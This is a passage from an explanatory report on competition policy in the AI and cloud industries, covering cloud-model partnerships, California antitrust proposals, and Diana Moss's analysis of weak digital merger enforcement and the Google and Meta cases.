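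Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a few developers to control the model layer. Narechania was sceptical in 2024, because some were smaller and worse than the leading closed models and some came with restrictions. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence. That scepticism now looks too strong, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Still, open models weaken the model developers' position much more than the cloud companies', because a business that downloads a free model needs chips to run it and will often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

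Customers can also use several models at once, and switching models is often easier than switching clouds. Even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, began offering Anthropic's models in its Copilot assistant in September 2025. This suggests a cloud company can earn more by selling a rival's model than by excluding it.

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, defends the partnerships as efficient. A young developer needs money, computing and customers, and a cloud company can supply all of them. Anthropic probably couldn't have paid for its early models without this kind of backing, and it now competes with both Google and OpenAI. This is a strong argument for allowing the investments, but a weaker one for exclusivity or access to a rival's confidential information, since the cloud companies could have provided the money without those terms.

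A regulator could also discourage investment. The US Chamber of Commerce, in comments that the California Law Revision Commission published, imagines an investor who wants to open a second produce market in a town but decides not to after seeing an evicted stallholder sue the existing one. Investors could likewise decide not to build data centres if the owners had to serve every rival who asked. A narrower rule against treating rival AI developers worse than other customers would be less likely to deter investment, and it would hardly affect a company like CoreWeave that mainly rents out computing.

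### What California did next

In January 2025 the commission's staff recommended a law on single-firm conduct and new rules for mergers, but nothing specific to AI. According to Morgan Lewis, the staff declined to single out large technology companies because dominant firms in any industry can harm competition by excluding rivals. Their decision was a defeat for the proposal for a digital regulator, but it fits the five authors' argument for a law that covers all companies.

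The California Law Revision Commission published its final recommendation on single-firm conduct in March 2026 and was still working on mergers in May, according to its *Antitrust Law* page. In April, the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary heard a bill to extend the Cartwright Act to monopolistic conduct by a single firm, which it analyses in *AB 1776* (2026). Such a law could apply to a cloud company that cut off a rival AI developer, even though it would not be specific to AI.

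California has also acted on pricing algorithms, the report's other main subject. Its law AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, targets collusion through shared pricing tools. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticises the law as too narrow because it covers only explicit collusion.

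## Did antitrust enforcers fail, and what does Moss propose?

Officials can stop an acquisition far more easily before it happens than they can undo it years later. Moss used the antitrust agencies' annual reports for 2001 to 2017 to examine how often they tried (*The Record of Weak U.S. Merger Enforcement in Big Tech*, 2019). She focused on internet service providers, web search portals and data processing, a main industry category for Google, Amazon and Facebook. Companies in this category reported just over 200 deals. The agencies sent nine second requests and challenged one deal, Google's purchase of ITA Software, which ended in a settlement. Moss put the challenge rate at 3 percent, compared with 13 percent across all industries.

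One challenge in 200 deals is a rate of half a percent. Moss gets 3 percent by counting only the deals cleared for review, of which there were about 34. This is sensible, since most reported deals raise no competition issue, but it leaves a very small sample. A 13 percent rate would have meant four or five challenges, so the gap Moss found amounts to three or four challenges over 17 years.

Moss later updated the figures three times. The last column of the table is an estimate, worked back from the percentages.

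| Period | Challenge rate, digital | Challenge rate, all industries | Digital challenges and clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2017 | 3% | 13% | 1 of about 34 |
| 2001–2019 | 2.5% | 15% | 1 of about 40 |
| 2001–2021 | 2% | 15% | 1 of about 50 |
| 2001–2022 | 3.6% | 15% | 2 of about 56 |

The change from 13 to 15 percent looks like a correction, because Moss (2021), in *Update on Digital Technology*, gives 15 percent for the original period too. It does not mean that the agencies got tougher elsewhere.

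Moss described the falling digital rate as a sign that enforcement was weakening. But until 2021 the only challenge was Google–ITA, and the rate fell because the number of deals grew. One more challenge then nearly doubled it. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022* lists six clearances in the category that year. Adding these and the one challenge to the earlier 1 challenge in 50 clearances gives 2 in 56, or 3.6 percent, which matches Moss's figure.

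The extra case was probably the FTC's lawsuit over Meta's purchase of Within. The Justice Department also sued UnitedHealth that year over its purchase of Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims, but UnitedHealth is mainly an insurer. The FTC didn't sue over Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision until December 2022, which was in fiscal 2023. The Meta case doesn't fit perfectly, because the category's only second request in fiscal 2022 came from the Justice Department. Moss may have classified the deal differently from the agencies.

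The gap is still too large to be an accident. If each of the 56 deals had had the average 15 percent chance of a challenge, the agencies would have challenged about eight on average, and the chance of two or fewer challenges would have been less than 1 percent. So the agencies treated digital deals differently, or the deals themselves were different.

### Why the rate can't settle the matter

If officials reviewed 50 deals and challenged one, their challenge rate would be 2 percent. The rate would be the same whether that deal was the only harmful one or they had missed nine others.

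The two agencies count more than lawsuits as challenges. In fiscal 2022 they counted 49 challenges, or 17 percent of their 291 clearances, according to the FTC. Only 12 were lawsuits to block a deal. In the rest, the companies settled, abandoned the deal or changed their plans. An average of 15 percent therefore probably includes many settlements, and a low rate in the digital category may mean that officials rarely demanded conditions as well as rarely sued.

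A low challenge rate can even accompany tough enforcement. *"Anti-Monopoly" Antitrust Enforcement* (Moss, August 2026) reports that the Biden administration had the lowest challenge rate of the last five administrations but the highest rate of abandoned deals. When companies abandon a deal early, officials have nothing to challenge. Moss did not account for this when she earlier called digital enforcement weak, though it could explain only a few of the missing cases, since the agencies had sent just nine second requests by 2017.

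The category also leaves out much of the AI stack. In December 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, a British company whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals use. The agency feared that Nvidia would withhold technology those rivals needed, and Nvidia dropped the deal about two months later. This is probably the most important merger challenge so far for AI computing, but Nvidia is a chip company, so the case almost certainly falls outside Moss's digital rate.

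The agencies sent second requests in about 25 percent of digital clearances, compared with 20 percent overall, which makes their record harder to interpret. They looked closely at Google's purchase of DoubleClick, Microsoft's of LinkedIn and Facebook's of Instagram, and challenged none of them. They may have found nothing wrong, or they may have found problems but expected to lose in court.

Moss considered several explanations in 2019. Companies might choose deals that were harmless or too small to attract attention. Officials might worry more about blocking a good merger than about allowing a bad one. They might lack the tools to analyse such complicated businesses, or the courts might demand too much proof that a small company would have become a serious rival. Moss thought the tools were adequate and was more troubled by the burden of proof.

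### From "extraordinarily weak" to "wait-and-see"

At first Moss had little doubt that the agencies had failed. In 2021 Moss called merger enforcement in digital technology "essentially nonexistent" and argued that stronger enforcement would have eased the monopoly problems that followed. In June 2023 Moss called it "extraordinarily weak".

By October 2024, Moss was asking whether the low challenge rate was a "bug", meaning officials had missed mergers that helped a few companies become powerful, or a "feature", meaning they may have been right to hold back in a young, fast-changing industry. Moss suggested that this restraint was one likely reason the United States had overtaken Europe in digital technology.

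In June 2025 Moss suggested that the data "may not support" the idea that the agencies had challenged too few digital mergers, and more likely showed that they were taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Moss attributed the idea that they had challenged too few to "some competition analysts", without mentioning having held it too.

Moss had known since 2019 that second requests were common and challenges rare, and the enforcement data had hardly changed by 2024. That year, Moss added evidence about the wider industry, some of which suggests that enforcers failed and some that they did not.

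Between 1980 and 2016, markups (the gap between a product's price and the cost of supplying it) rose in the category, and fewer new firms entered it. Both trends could mean that established firms had gained market power. But software costs a lot to write and very little to copy, so its markup can be high even in a competitive market. Digital firms were also much more productive than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were lazy monopolists. However, their high productivity doesn't show whether the industry would have done even better with more competitors. None of this evidence is specific to cloud computing or AI.

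Moss rejects the idea that officials held back out of conservative ideology, because they were still holding back when the Chicago School, which distrusted antitrust intervention, was losing influence. This is a reasonable argument about their motives, but it doesn't show that they were right to hold back. Officials can have good reasons to wait and see and still wait too long, so the 2025 explanation is compatible with the 2023 criticism.

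Moss repeats some of that criticism in the 2025 article. She calls the response to the big firms' acquisitions "muted, at best" and warns against letting market power persist in the hope that some new technology will end it.

### Static and dynamic competition

This change reflects a disagreement about what competition is. Static analysis examines a narrowly defined market at one moment, mainly to determine whether a merger would raise prices. Dynamic analysis examines how firms compete over time by inventing products, including ones that make the old market irrelevant.

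Suppose a cloud company wants to buy a start-up that is designing a cheaper AI chip but hasn't sold any. Enforcers using a static analysis would find little to worry about, because no current customer loses a supplier. Using a dynamic analysis, they would ask whether the start-up might have forced prices down within five years, and whether the buyer's money would get the chip to market sooner. The answers could favour either side, so dynamic analysis could lead to more enforcement or less.

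Moss wants officials to give more weight to innovation while still controlling the power of the largest firms. That would help with purchases of small companies. But she offers no test for cases where the two approaches conflict, and says more work is needed.

Moss also suggests that enforcers gave more weight to dynamic competition while the big platforms were growing, and later went back to static analysis. The cases from 2022 don't fit this very well. The FTC argued that Meta could have built its own virtual-reality fitness app instead of buying Within, and that the purchase would reduce future innovation. That is a dynamic argument, and the FTC lost because the court found too little evidence for it.

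### An expert commission, studies and guidance

Moss made three proposals in October 2024. The next administration should set up an expert commission to work out the best mix of antitrust, regulation and other policies such as privacy law. The antitrust agencies should study past digital mergers, including those they investigated but let through. They should also publish guidance on remedies, explaining how they would restore competition after winning a case. The Justice Department had withdrawn its guidance on merger remedies in 2022, and the FTC's was 12 years old.

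The studies are the most useful of these ideas because they could help answer the question that the challenge rate leaves open. Google's purchase of Looker would be a good subject. Moss urged the Justice Department to examine it in July 2019, and the press reported a closer review that October, but the department cleared the deal by early November. A study could check whether Looker's software still worked as well with rival clouds, whether its prices rose, and whether other start-ups took its place. The hardest part would be estimating what Looker would have done if it had stayed independent.

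Moss is wary of breakups as a remedy for digital firms, though not of breakups in general. If scale and network effects made a market tip towards one company, it might tip again after a court split that company up. A breakup could also damage services that depend on several parts of a business working together. But Moss acknowledges that the 1984 breakup of the telephone company AT&T encouraged competition and innovation, and in September 2026 Moss's institute called for the breakup of Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

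Rules set in advance, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, let officials act without first winning a long court case. Moss calls this kind of regulation "no panacea" and cites a 2024 report to the European Commission by the former central banker Mario Draghi, which says that Europe's rules hamper innovation in technology. But the big platforms had to comply with the Act only from March 2024, six months before the report came out, so its criticism is weak evidence of the Act's effects. Moss does not rule out lighter regulation alongside antitrust.

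### Google and Meta in court

Moss treated two monopoly cases as tests, the first of which concerned Google's search engine. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally kept a monopoly, helped by contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. In 2025 Moss called the next stage of the case a "test balloon" for breaking up a digital ecosystem.

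In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He was cautious partly because he saw AI chatbots as a new source of competition for search. He also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini assistant. *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement* (Moss, July 2026) says that he rejected much of what the government had asked for and that the decision is under appeal.

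The second case is more directly about mergers. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020, arguing that the purchases had protected a monopoly in social networking. Moss expected a "telling verdict" on whether officials should have challenged the purchases at the time.

Meta won the FTC's monopoly case against it in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, and had failed to do so because Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC is appealing, according to *One Year In*, a review of the Trump administration's antitrust record.

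The verdict doesn't settle the question Moss hoped it would. The court had to decide whether Meta was a monopoly in 2025, 13 years after it bought Instagram. In a 2012 merger case, a court would have considered whether the purchase was likely to harm competition in the years ahead. The FTC would have lost in 2025 even if Meta had faced too little competition for several years before TikTok grew large.

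The case supports Moss's view that undoing market power late is a poor use of antitrust. But it also supports those who favour waiting, because a new competitor arrived without a breakup. Google's case is weaker evidence about mergers because it concerned contracts. Both cases took about five years to decide, and ChatGPT was released while they were pending.

### Moss's position in 2026

In her two 2026 texts, Moss criticises the Biden administration's enforcers, this time mainly for bringing the wrong cases. She calls their lawsuits over Within, Activision and Change Healthcare "experimental". The government lost all three, though the court in the Change Healthcare case ordered the sale of one part of the business. The Biden administration won 63 percent of its attempts to block mergers in court, while the Obama administration tried less often and won 80 percent.

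Moss fears that such defeats will encourage companies to try similar deals and make officials afraid to challenge them. None of the 41 deals that Snyder counted between 2024 and 2026 led to a lawsuit, which is consistent with her fear, but those deals may have been harmless.

Moss also argues that the focus on technology drew resources away from food, healthcare and other industries where people feel high prices directly. Her evidence is that companies in most of the consumer industries she examined abandoned mergers less often than average. This evidence is rather indirect, because she gives no matching figure for technology and no figures for staff or spending.

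Moss has more sympathy for officials who opposed hospital mergers than for those who opposed Amazon's purchase of iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. The companies dropped that deal in January 2024. Moss says officials overlooked iRobot's new competitors and weak finances, and that iRobot left the industry soon afterwards. If she is right, the deal might have kept a struggling company in business.

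The July report sets out a "center-left" programme. Moss would keep consumer welfare as the antitrust test, as long as it covers quality, choice and innovation as well as price. She would make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case and harder for companies to defend a merger by promising savings. The programme keeps the 2024 call for new guidance on remedies but doesn't include the expert commission. Moss opposes the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill aimed at large platforms, and says existing law can reach the conduct it targets.

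Neither text discusses AI. The proposal that could matter most for it is a legal presumption against harmful vertical mergers. This might require a cloud company that wanted to buy a model developer to show that the deal would not harm competition. It might also have helped the government in the Activision and Change Healthcare cases, where officials feared that the merged company would put rivals at a disadvantage. Moss criticises these lawsuits but proposes a change that would make similar ones easier to win. Those positions are consistent if the problem was that officials brought cases the law did not yet support. But a merger rule might not cover the minority stakes and computing contracts that cloud companies have mostly used in AI.
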